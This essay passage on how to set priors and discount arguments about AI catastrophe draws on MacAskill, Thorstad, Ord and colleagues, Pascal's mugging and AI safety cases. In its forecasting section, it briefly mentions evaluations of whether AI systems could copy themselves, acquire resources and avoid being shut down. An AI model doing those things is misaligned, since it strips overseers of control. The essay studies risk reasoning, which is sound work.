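Both classes are defensible. A sceptic can object that rival species competed for food and land over many generations, whereas people design AI systems and choose which to keep. Her opponent can object that trains and bicycles never made plans, and that people could always stop using them. Each thinks the other's class leaves out the most important feature. Using the rival-species class also assumes that a more capable AI exists and competes with us. If we give those assumptions a joint probability of 40%, the prior for the whole conclusion falls from 50% to 20%, which is still forty times the sceptic's figure.

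A reader who can't choose between the classes could average them. Suppose she puts 90% of her trust in the technologies and 10% in the species. Her prior is then 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.5%, and nearly all of it comes from the class she trusts less. To keep her prior below 1%, she would have to put at most about 1% of her trust in the species class.

Failed predictions of doom are harder to use as evidence. Every prediction that humanity would be extinct by some past date has failed, but if one had come true, nobody would be here to count it. The failures do show that people readily produce such predictions. A reader can count this against the next argument for doom or use it to set a low prior, but doing both would count the same evidence twice.

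### The prior on living at a special time

Priors can also come from a general principle. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, examines the claim that we are among the most influential people who will ever live, out of an astronomical number. He defines influence as how much good a person can expect to do with a given amount of resources. He starts from the self-sampling assumption, roughly that before looking at any evidence, you should consider yourself equally likely to be anyone who ever lives. So your prior for being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland should be 100 in 5.4 million. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, your prior for being among the million most influential should be one in 100 million.

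To raise that prior to one in ten, we would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. MacAskill points out that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a ratio of around 3, and that statisticians call a ratio of 100 decisive. The arguments that we are so influential are informal ones about the future, and he can't see how they could be millions of times stronger than a good trial.

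He also thinks the claim is "fishy", which is different from being improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about one in 10⁶⁸, yet we believe it when we see it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them, because an unshuffled pack is likely to be in order. There are likewise other explanations for why our own time seems so important. We notice what is happening around us more easily than what happened long ago, and people who want more action against extinction have a motive to exaggerate the danger. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si told his ruler that his chance to unify the world was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

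MacAskill concludes that when a chain of reasoning leads to the conclusion that we live at the most influential time ever, the reasoning has probably gone wrong. He applies this to the view, associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that the first superintelligent AI will determine the whole future of civilisation. If that view is true and such an AI is near, our time is the most influential, so anyone who can't accept that conclusion has to reject at least one of the two premises. This is a Moorean reversal that starts from a very low prior that our time is the most influential.

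The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments on MacAskill's 2019 post, which had suggested a prior of one in 100,000 or less for this century being the most influential. Ord thought that the argument's conclusion depended mostly on this prior and that the prior was wrong. He argued that when possible times stretch indefinitely into the future, we should give later times less probability instead of choosing an end date and spreading the probability evenly. Some decisive events can also happen only once. If humanity dies out or one set of values takes permanent control, no later century can be decisive.

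Laplace's rule shows how much this matters. If no such event has happened in *n* centuries, the rule gives the next century a chance of 1/(*n* + 2). The last column of the table applies a likelihood ratio of 100, which is MacAskill's own figure. He bases it on the thought that at least one of the past hundred centuries would have seemed decisive to the people living in it.

| How we set the prior for this century | Prior | After a likelihood ratio of 100 |
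|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 100,000 centuries | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Laplace's rule, 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 2,002 | 5% |
| Laplace's rule, 100 centuries since farming began | 1 in 102 | 50% |

Part of this disagreement is about where to count the fact that we live early in history. Ord includes it in the prior, while MacAskill treats it as evidence. Together with other evidence of this kind, it brings MacAskill's own credence to between 0.1% and 1%, a range he calls "very made-up and very unstable". Either method is acceptable as long as we count the fact only once.

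MacAskill's low prior applies to a claim that includes an enormous future population, so it also has less to do with catastrophe than it may seem to. Someone who is certain that AI will soon kill everybody doesn't expect that population to exist, so the prior doesn't count against her view. It does count against the view that AI will determine the future and could go well or badly, because if it goes well, people alive today will have been among the most influential ever.

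### The time of carols

In December 2025, Thorstad and the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell began a dispute about whether improbable-sounding claims need special support. It concerned longtermism, the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the very distant future. Many longtermists conclude that reducing the risk of human extinction has astronomical value. Thorstad had argued in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that people who think the risk is high can't easily reach this conclusion without the time of perils hypothesis that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level.

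Suppose instead that the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity would then survive four more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that average to five, which is a great benefit but not an astronomical one.

Thorstad judged the time of perils hypothesis to be probably false. Yetter-Chappell (2025) replies in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that this isn't enough, because even a 1% chance of an astronomically valuable future can make the average value of preventing extinction very high. He warns against choosing the most probable model of the future and ignoring the rest. The reader with two reference classes would make this mistake if she adopted 0.5% as her prior because she trusted the technologies more.

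Thorstad responded with a blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), in which he objects to giving strong claims a probability such as 1% without substantial new evidence. For comparison, he invents the time of carols hypothesis, that everyone in the future will spend their lives tied up and listening to endless Christmas carols. He would readily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. We can invent any number of such stories that are incompatible with each other, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. At most a hundred of them can have a probability of 1%, and nearly all the rest must have far less.

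He thinks the time of perils hypothesis is also very specific, at least in the versions that support the highest estimates of value. These require a present risk of about 10% to 20% a century, a fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then perhaps a billion years without relapse. He says it is not obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

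David Mathers, a commenter on Thorstad's post, isn't sure that Thorstad is wrong about the time of perils, but he thinks the carols are a poor comparison. He argues that many more possible histories would count as a time of perils than as a time of carols. He likens the first to the claim that there will be cars on Mars in 2120, and the second to the claim that there will be a humanoid crate-stacking robot there nicknamed Carol. Longtermists have also given arguments that the present risk is high, whereas nobody has argued for the carols. Mathers's most important objection is that people generally don't want to die, so they will probably try to bring about a long period of low risk, but hardly anyone will work towards compulsory carols.

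The same questions apply to the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe. The claim isn't especially specific, because it covers many possible histories, though a detailed story of how one AI system takes over would be. But almost nobody wants a catastrophe, and many people will work to prevent one. Mathers's last test therefore gives the claim a lower prior, so a proponent needs to explain why those people would fail. Steps 2 and 3 of the AI argument are attempts to explain this.

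Mathers also gives some weight to first reactions. The time of carols immediately sounds silly to everyone, unlike the time of perils. But philosophers' reactions to serious claims vary widely. According to Yetter-Chappell, Thorstad finds it "gag-inducingly counterintuitive" that superintelligent AI might radically improve safety, and Yetter-Chappell regards this as a failure of imagination. Thorstad reports that journals often reject his criticisms of such ideas because editors think the ideas too weak to need criticising. One editor called some of the arguments "silly napkin-math". Mathers replies that leading journals regularly publish longtermist philosophy. He guesses that most philosophers have no idea how plausible the time of perils hypothesis is, beyond thinking it quite unlikely.

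A first reaction is good evidence when it comes from experience of similar cases, as when a mechanic dislikes the sound of an engine. Nobody has such experience with superintelligent AI. A strong sense of absurdity may be enough to dismiss the carols, but we can't use it to judge whether a catastrophe has a probability of 1% or 0.01%.

### Who has the burden of proof?

Thorstad holds that strong claims about the distant future have negligible probability by default, and that anyone who wants to assign them a higher probability must argue for it at length. In the comments on his post, Yetter-Chappell calls this "stacking the deck". He thinks reasonable people can disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that some of Thorstad's own assumptions are extremely strong. For example, Thorstad seems to him to assume that people could not possibly settle other star systems within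 two thousand years. Yetter-Chappell can't imagine being so confident about technology even a few centuries ahead. He concludes that neither side's priors are justified by default, and that anyone who wants to change another person's mind must offer an argument.

He is right that assigning a negligible probability is a strong claim. If someone's prior for a claim is 10⁻¹⁵, it would take about ten independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, to bring her to 1%. Nine such arguments would still leave her almost certain that the claim is false. A prior that low may be justified for the carols, because we know of nothing that would bring them about. But people have at least proposed causes for the fall in risk in the time of perils hypothesis, such as settling other planets, and she needs to explain why these deserve almost no weight.

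As a commenter on Yetter-Chappell's earlier post noticed, we can't decide who must argue for their prior by checking who has the smallest numbers. Someone who gives the time of perils hypothesis a probability of 10% sounds modest compared with someone who gives it 10⁻²⁰, but she may also be committed to some tiny probabilities. If she thinks humanity has a 10% chance of surviving for a billion years, she has to accept that the average risk of extinction on that path is only about one in 4 million per century.

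The commenter later withdrew the objection, having worked out that the future can have an infinite expected length even if the risk falls slowly, to 1/*N* in the *N*th century. That is true, but the expected length in centuries is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which adds up to only about 17 centuries over the first billion years. The commenter therefore withdrew the objection too soon, because an enormous expected future within that time requires very small risks. Estimating such small risks isn't necessarily overconfident, though. Whether a tiny probability is reasonable depends on the evidence for it, and people who had already survived a million centuries would have excellent evidence that humanity is hard to destroy.

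Yetter-Chappell also complains that Thorstad misread him. He says that his post explained how to combine several models of the future, that its 1% was only an illustration, and that he wasn't trying to persuade anyone who considers the time of perils hypothesis negligible. A footnote in the post supports this, since he allows there that people may give claims a vanishingly low credence if they sincerely think it warranted. But he also tells readers that the hypothesis "can (and should)" affect their judgements, which presupposes that its probability isn't negligible, and he mostly leaves it to others to argue for that.

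Thorstad replies that academic readers already know that small probabilities can matter. He called the arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive so that readers could decide how improbable it is. Mathers points out that this doesn't fully answer the complaint. If someone's case depends on a claim having a negligible probability, she should tell readers so, because showing only that the claim is unlikely won't be enough.

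### Forecasters who could not persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) tested whether discussion could close a gap of this kind between 11 people worried about AI, all experts in relevant fields, and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. A sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to move from 0.12% to 20%.

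The participants discussed their reasons and looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' estimates implied that learning the answer would narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. Neither group moved far towards the other during the study.

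The institute found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards and how quickly. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave a 40% chance.

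They also disagreed about method. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help us predict the future and expected the world to keep changing slowly. So the groups differed about both priors and likelihood ratios, and a new argument of the same kind could do little to reduce their disagreement. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so we can't infer from it how common either view is.

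In 2026 the institute reported that recent results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. This is evidence that people will build advanced AI, which is step 1 of the AI argument, and that they will do so sooner. It is not direct evidence about misalignment or catastrophe, because a system can do well on mathematics problems whatever its goals are. The sceptics in the 2024 study already expected very capable AI by 2100, so they could accept the finding and keep most of their doubts about the later steps. But a sceptic now has a reason to raise her low prior if it depends on the assumption that the world changes slowly. Faster progress would also leave developers less time to learn how to align their systems, which could make step 2 more probable.

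## The chance that the argument is mistaken, and the limits it sets

People who can't agree on a prior may still agree on how often arguments of a certain kind go wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Because the report's argument could be mistaken, that figure is really the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Among a billion arguments that seemed sound, many would probably have hidden flaws, so the chance that this one is flawed may be much greater than one in a billion.

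Let X be the claim that the catastrophe occurs, and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The last term, P(not A), is the flaw probability. "Sound" is looser here than in logic, because it has to cover arguments that aren't deductive. An argument is sound if it contains no mistake that makes its stated result unreliable, and leaving out important evidence counts as a mistake.

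The report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Her credence in the catastrophe should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, she should conclude that the report was flawed, because that is much more likely than that a one in a billion event occurred. Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, also distinguishes between the confidence stated in an argument and the confidence we should have after allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong.

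Allowing for the chance that an argument is mistaken can lower the probability it gives as well as raise it, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. It raises an extremely low probability, because almost any other figure is higher, and lowers an extremely high one. A stated probability of 10% will hardly change if the chance of a flaw is small.

They also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and that we should take reports at face value. The probability of the catastrophe is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

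### How often arguments go wrong

An argument about risk can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, we need a theory of gravity, a model of which bodies matter and where they are, and a calculation of their paths. The theory only has to be good enough for the purpose, as Newton's is for asteroids. If the calculations are equally reliable whatever the theory and model,

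P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate given the theory) × P(calculations are correct)

Ord and colleagues give historical examples of each kind of failure. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years, less than a hundredth of the real figure. His theory was inadequate because nobody then knew about radioactivity, which produces heat inside the Earth. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

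The paper also collects some error rates:

| Kind of work | Share with errors |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that journals would retract if all received the scrutiny top journals do | 0.1% to 1% |
| Doses of drugs given in hospitals | 1% to 2% |
| Statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11% |
| Spreadsheets in real-world use | about 88% |

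This table doesn't directly give the probability that an argument is flawed. Most of the statistical errors were slips in rounding or copying, which may not have affected the conclusions. On the other hand, a journal retracts a paper only if somebody notices a serious problem, so the first row probably understates how many papers are seriously flawed. None of the rows covers informal arguments about technology that doesn't exist yet. It would be surprising if those arguments were more reliable than published medical research, but we don't know how much less reliable they are.

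### The colliders

The paper's main example is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. One worry was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert all the ordinary matter on Earth into more of itself. In 1999 Dar, De Rujula and colleagues argued that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe. If these collisions produced dangerous strangelets, stars would absorb some of them and explode, and we would see more such explosions than we do. They concluded that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation.

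The argument has about 30 steps. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance that at least one is mistaken is about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

The safety case for the collider contained a serious mistake. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and the Moon had survived billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if such collisions usually destroyed planets, any surviving observers would have much the same evidence as we do. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the mistake with evidence about when planets formed, and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year, so the original conclusion still held.

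The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, raised a different fear, that it might create a black hole. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, but nobody had tested the theory that predicts this. In 2008 Giddings and Mangano therefore gave three arguments, each covering the possibility that the ones before it fail:

- Several different physical theories imply that the black holes would evaporate.
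- If they didn't evaporate, they could be harmless when cosmic rays make them and dangerous when a collider does only if they quickly lost their electric charge, and current physics suggests that they couldn't.
- If they were stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than it will naturally last, or have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praise the use of several arguments, because each new argument reduces the chance that they are all flawed, as long as it doesn't share all the weaknesses of the old ones. If three arguments were independent and each had a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. If one mistaken assumption about gravity would ruin all three, that chance could be close to 1%.

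### Limits on the discount

To use the formula for other arguments, it helps to have shorter names. Let q be the probability that the argument is sound, r the probability it states, and b the credence we would have in the conclusion if the argument were flawed. Then

credence = qr + (1 − q)b

We may have little idea what b is, but it can't be less than 0 or more than 1. So

qr ≤ credence ≤ qr + 1 − q

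Suppose the conclusion of an argument is that AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument is sound, and she would put the chance of catastrophe at 1% if it weren't. Her credence in catastrophe should be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 10.8%. She is 80% confident that the argument contains a serious mistake, yet it should leave her fairly worried. If she gives the argument a 20% chance of being sound, her credence in catastrophe must be between 10% and 90%, whatever she thinks the chance would be if the argument were unsound.

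Subtracting her credence from r gives

discount = (1 − q) × (r − b)

In this example the discount is 0.8 × 0.49 = 0.392. The discount is large only if the argument is likely to be flawed and the reader would believe something very different without it. If b is greater than r, as in the report about a one-in-a-billion risk, the discount is negative and the reader's credence is above the stated figure.

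For a deductive proof, r is 1, so the lower limit becomes q ≤ credence, which is the inequality behind the Moorean reversal. For other arguments, the limit is q ≤ credence/r, so doubting the conclusion still gives us a reason to doubt the argument, but a weaker one.

### What each side has to believe

Suppose a sceptic accepts that the argument would justify a credence of 0.5 if it were sound, but her credence in catastrophe is one in a million. Then q × 0.5 can't be more than one in a million, so q is at most two in a million. If she saw half a million arguments as good as this one, she would have to expect no more than one of them to be sound. A less extreme sceptic has a much easier task:

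| Credence in catastrophe | Highest q if the argument states 50% | Highest q if the argument states 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% |
| One in a million | 0.0002% | 0.002% |

The view that nearly all long, informal arguments about the future go wrong could support a q of 2%, but not one of two in a million, because nobody has checked enough such arguments to know that so few are sound. We can be that confident that Zeno's argument is wrong only because we have seen faster runners overtake slower ones. To justify a q that low, a sceptic about AI would need other evidence against catastrophe that is almost as strong.

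A confident pessimist has a similar problem. Suppose he regards his argument as a proof, so that r is 1, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it were flawed. To be 99% sure of catastrophe, he needs

q + 0.1 × (1 − q) ≥ 0.99

which means that the flaw probability, 1 − q, can be at most about 1.1%. That is close to the share of biomedical papers that would deserve retraction, and his argument is about machines that nobody has built. He can afford a higher flaw probability if he has other reasons to expect catastrophe:

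| Credence in catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Highest flaw probability that allows 99% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 98% | 50% |

In the last row, he would be almost as pessimistic if he had never heard the argument, so most of his case must rest on something else.

The formula also applies to reassuring arguments, including safety cases. The optimist calculated that his four safeguards left a one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe. If there is a 10% chance that his reasoning is flawed, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is, the probability of catastrophe rises to about 2%, two hundred times his figure. To keep it near one in ten thousand, he has to show that his reasoning is extremely reliable or that we would be safe even if it were flawed.

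### Discounting only once

A reader who assigns her own probabilities to the steps of an argument may already have allowed for mistakes in it. The last step of the AI argument is that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe. Suppose she thinks the reasons for this step would justify a probability of 0.9 if they were good, but there is a 50% chance that they are confused, in which case she would assign 0.1. Her probability for the step is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If she assigns 0.8 and 0.5 to the earlier steps, the product of all three is 0.2.

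She might now reflect that the argument has a 50% chance of being confused, and halve the 0.2. But that is the same confusion she has already allowed for. We can check this by leaving it out of the step and applying the formula to the whole argument:

| | Last step | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons are good | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Reasons are confused | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Average of the two | | 0.20 |

Either method gives 0.2, and using both would give 0.1 or less. If she applied a 50% discount again at every step, she would get 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, an eighth of the right answer.

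So the formula applies to a probability stated on the assumption that the reasoning is right. If a reader's figures for the steps already include all her doubts, she has no reason to discount their product. If she later thinks of a new doubt, such as that a word changes meaning between two steps, she can revise the affected figure or discount the whole argument, but not both.

The same confusion can arise when people tell each other their credences. *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends distinguishing a person's credence "by my lights" from her credence "all things considered". She might say that the evidence as she sees it supports 0.8, but she believes 0.6 because other sensible people disagree. If she reports only the 0.6, a listener may lower it again for the same disagreement. Likewise, before discounting an expert's estimate, we should ask whether he has already discounted it.

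### Two numbers that are easy to abuse

To use the formula, we need a value for b, and Ord and colleagues admit that we usually have very little idea what it is. One way to estimate it is to imagine learning that the argument is flawed, but not what the flaw is. For an argument about AI, b will then be close to the reader's credence before she heard the argument, so people who disagree about the prior will also disagree about b. The value of b also depends on the kind of flaw. If someone copied a number wrongly, the real answer may be close to the stated one, but if the underlying theory is wrong, the real answer could be almost anything.

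How much the value of b matters depends on the argument. When q is 0.2 and r is 0.5, raising b from 1% to 10% raises the reader's credence from 10.8% to 18%, and the credence can't fall below 10% whatever b is. But when the stated risk is one in a billion and the probability of a flaw is one in 10,000, the estimated risk depends almost entirely on b. It is about one in a billion if b is one in a million, and one in 100,000 if b is one in ten. The formula matters most when the stated probability is tiny, which is also when its result is most open to disagreement.

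A worse problem is that people can choose q to get the answer they want. Rearranging the formula gives

q = (credence − b) / (r − b)

so there is a q for every credence between b and r. A reader who would like to believe that the risk is 2%, and has the same r and b as before, only has to declare that q is about 0.02. She can present this as humility about a difficult argument even though she worked it out backwards.

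In Hiller and Hasan's *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023), a character called Pascal does much the same thing. A mugger promises him days of bliss in return for his wallet, and Pascal replies that the more days the mugger promises, the less likely he is to deliver them. When the mugger produces a huge number of colleagues who all make the same promise, Pascal switches to a formula in which the probability falls much faster. The mugger calls this ad hoc, and Pascal admits that he has no idea what the formula should be and knows only that he wants to keep his wallet.

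To avoid this, a reader could base q on how often arguments of similar length and quality have been sound, and use the same figure for a comparable argument whose conclusion she likes. If she gives the argument that AI will be catastrophic a 2% chance of being sound, and an equally speculative argument that safeguards will work a 60% chance, she should be able to explain why the second is so much better. If she lowers q because the conclusion seems improbable, as in a Moorean reversal, she can't then cite the low q as an independent reason to doubt the conclusion.

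### Very small probabilities

The mugger comes from *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), a short dialogue about a problem that Yudkowsky had named two years earlier. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to reward him. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep his word. He values his wallet as much as one happy day, and values a thousand happy days a thousand times as much as one. So the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The offer is worth 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days on average, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

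One might hope that Pascal could escape by allowing for his own mistakes. Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues the dialogue to find out. Pascal's friend Arnauld points out that a person can easily confuse 10⁻¹⁶ with 10⁻¹⁹, and that this would turn a good bargain into a bad one. Suppose there are two kinds of mugger, equally common, who deserve probabilities of 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻²⁰. Pascal is hopeless at telling them apart, so his guess is no better than a coin toss. Whichever he guesses, the average probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Now a mugger offers him a reward that would be worth 1.5 days on average if his guess were right:

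| Pascal's guess | Days offered | Real average value |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.75 days |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 7,500 days |

To get the most happy days on average, he should plan to refuse the mugger who seems more honest and accept the offer from the one who seems less honest. The second mugger has to promise far more to make up for seeming dishonest, and there is an even chance that this mugger is really the more honest kind, which would make the offer worth 15,000 days on average. Allowing for mistakes therefore protects him from some muggers but makes him more vulnerable to others.

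In a more realistic model, Pascal's guesses are inaccurate but not worthless. He expects the right probability to be around 10⁻¹⁶, give or take a factor of a hundred, and his guesses are typically wrong by a factor of a thousand. Russell calculates that Pascal should divide a guess of 10⁻¹² by 225 and multiply a guess of 10⁻²⁰ by about 1,500. These figures don't seem to follow from the model's assumptions. After a guess of 10⁻¹², the right probability is more likely than not to be below 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, but a small chance that it is far higher raises the average to about 2.6 × 10⁻¹², which is more than he guessed. By the same calculation, he should multiply a guess of 10⁻²⁰ by about 900,000. If Russell's figures are mistaken, this is the kind of calculation error that Ord and colleagues warn about, but his general conclusion still holds. Pascal should lower guesses that are surprisingly high and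 raise those that are surprisingly low. A lowered guess is still above zero, so a mugger can always overcome the discount by promising more.

Probabilities in the debate about AI are rarely this small, but the problem affects extreme sceptics. Hardly anyone has enough experience with such figures to tell a one in a million risk of catastrophe from a one in 10,000 risk. If a sceptic thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right, her credence in catastrophe should be about one in 20,000, fifty times higher than one in a million. People can sometimes estimate tiny probabilities accurately, as when they run lotteries, but they can do so there because the number of tickets is known.

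### Deciding what to do

The discussion so far has been about what to believe, but deciding what to do also depends on how much is at stake, how burdensome precautions would be and whether they would work. Yetter-Chappell's point that a 1% chance of an enormous good can be worth pursuing is about action, and isn't a reason to raise the 1% estimate. Similarly, a danger doesn't become less likely because the precautions against it would be burdensome.

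Ord and colleagues discuss the probability first and then the stakes. If a collider destroyed the Earth, at least 6.5 billion people would die, so a probability p of this is at least as bad as 6.5 billion × p certain deaths. If we are willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the physics, the probability that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the probability b of disaster if it is flawed, must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one in 10,000 such arguments is flawed, b must be below 0.15%. They think nobody should assume so low a figure without a substantial argument, and they conclude that the collider's safety report should not be the last word. A critic could accept their probabilities and still reject this conclusion by arguing that the physics was worth a greater risk.

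Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything. We can't be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two risks cancel out. Hiller and Hasan suggest that Pascal can resist the mugger in a similar way. Unseen beings might reward him just as generously for keeping his wallet, and if their rewards are as likely as the mugger's, he can ignore both. This reply works only when the possibilities balance. If someone can describe how a collider or an AI system might cause a disaster, but not how leaving it switched off would, they have a reason to think the possibilities don't balance.

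When the possibilities don't balance, we might ignore any probability below some threshold, but the threshold would be arbitrary. The Effective Altruism Forum's article on *Pascal's mugging* also points out that whether a risk falls below the threshold can depend on how we describe the risk. A one in 100 chance of extinction per century is the same as a chance of about one in 5.2 billion per minute. If we ignored anything below one in a million, we would ignore this risk when it was stated per minute but not when it was stated per century.

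Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, use a thought experiment to show that the difficulty is more fundamental. You are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999. That seems a good trade, so you accept. He then offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die that night.

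Any theory of how to value such chances must do one of three things:

- A timid theory lets you refuse one of the trades, although it would make the prize enormously greater for a tiny increase in risk.
- A reckless theory tells you to give up any certain benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one.
- A non-transitive theory allows each ticket to be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

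Each of these has a serious problem. The simplest timid theory puts an upper limit on how good things can be. How much it matters to help people here could then depend on how well life went in distant galaxies long ago, because we can't add much if the universe is already close to the limit. Other timid theories ignore the most extreme outcomes whose combined probability is below some threshold. But then saving one life with a probability just above the threshold is at least as good as saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it.

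Recklessness leads to an obsession with infinity. If any small chance of a large enough finite reward is better than a certain benefit, the same chance of an infinite reward must be better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that could use its resources to build a utopia, but spends nearly all of them looking for a way to achieve infinite value. The search keeps failing and the people grow more certain that it is hopeless, but they carry on because they are never completely certain. Beckstead and Thomas don't endorse any of the three options. They are not inclined to give up transitivity, but think their arguments could reasonably make someone more willing to do so.

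A reader whose credence in an AI catastrophe is 10.8% can decide whether to support a precaution without solving this paradox, by weighing its cost against how much it would reduce the risk. People commonly insure their houses against much less likely disasters. The sceptic whose credence is one in a million is closer to the difficult cases. With eight billion people alive, that credence in human extinction would amount to 8,000 expected deaths. She may still reasonably refuse to pay for a precaution that is expensive or unlikely to work. But if she refuses only because the probability is so small, she needs a view about when small probabilities matter, and lowering her credence to one in a billion would not give her one.

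## Arguments that an AI system is safe

A company that wants to release a powerful AI system needs an argument that the system won't cause a disaster. It can present this argument as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety cases come from safety-critical industries.

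A safety case divides a top claim into subclaims, and divides those further until evidence can support each one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a top claim that deploying an AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Its two subclaims are that the system would not give attackers significant extra help with conventional attacks, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

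Nobody can test a system for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the second subclaim rests partly on the developer's promise to take the system offline within seven days if a new kind of attack appears. This promise depends on three further subclaims: that the developer will detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more days, and switch the system off within one day after that.

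Each step also needs a side-claim that explains why the evidence or the subclaims are enough. For example, a successful test of a company's emergency procedure is good evidence only if its staff would follow the procedure in a real emergency.

The developer's argument depends on all of these claims, and each is only probable, so a safety case is also a chain of uncertain steps. The probability that all the claims are true is again a lower bound on the probability that the system is safe, because the system can be safe even if one of them is false.

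### Ten subclaims at 95%

Suppose a safety case has ten necessary subclaims and an evaluator is 95% confident of each. If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If she doesn't know how they are related, she can conclude only that the probability is at least 50%, because by Adams's theorem the 5% uncertainties in the ten subclaims could add up to 50%.

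| How the ten subclaims are related | Probability that all are true |
|---|---|
| No two can be false together | 50% |
| Independent | 60% |
| A shared cause has a 4% chance of making all ten false | 86% |
| All true or all false together | 95% |

The third row could describe a case where one security team is responsible for everything the subclaims describe, with a 4% chance that the team is too short of staff to do any of it. That chance accounts for most of the 5% doubt about each subclaim, leaving about 1% for separate failures. The shared cause raises overall confidence because failures tend to happen together, so fewer possible futures contain any failure.

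This is true only if the evaluator's 95% already allows for the staffing problem. If she overlooked it, she has to multiply her 60% by 0.96, which makes the total slightly worse.

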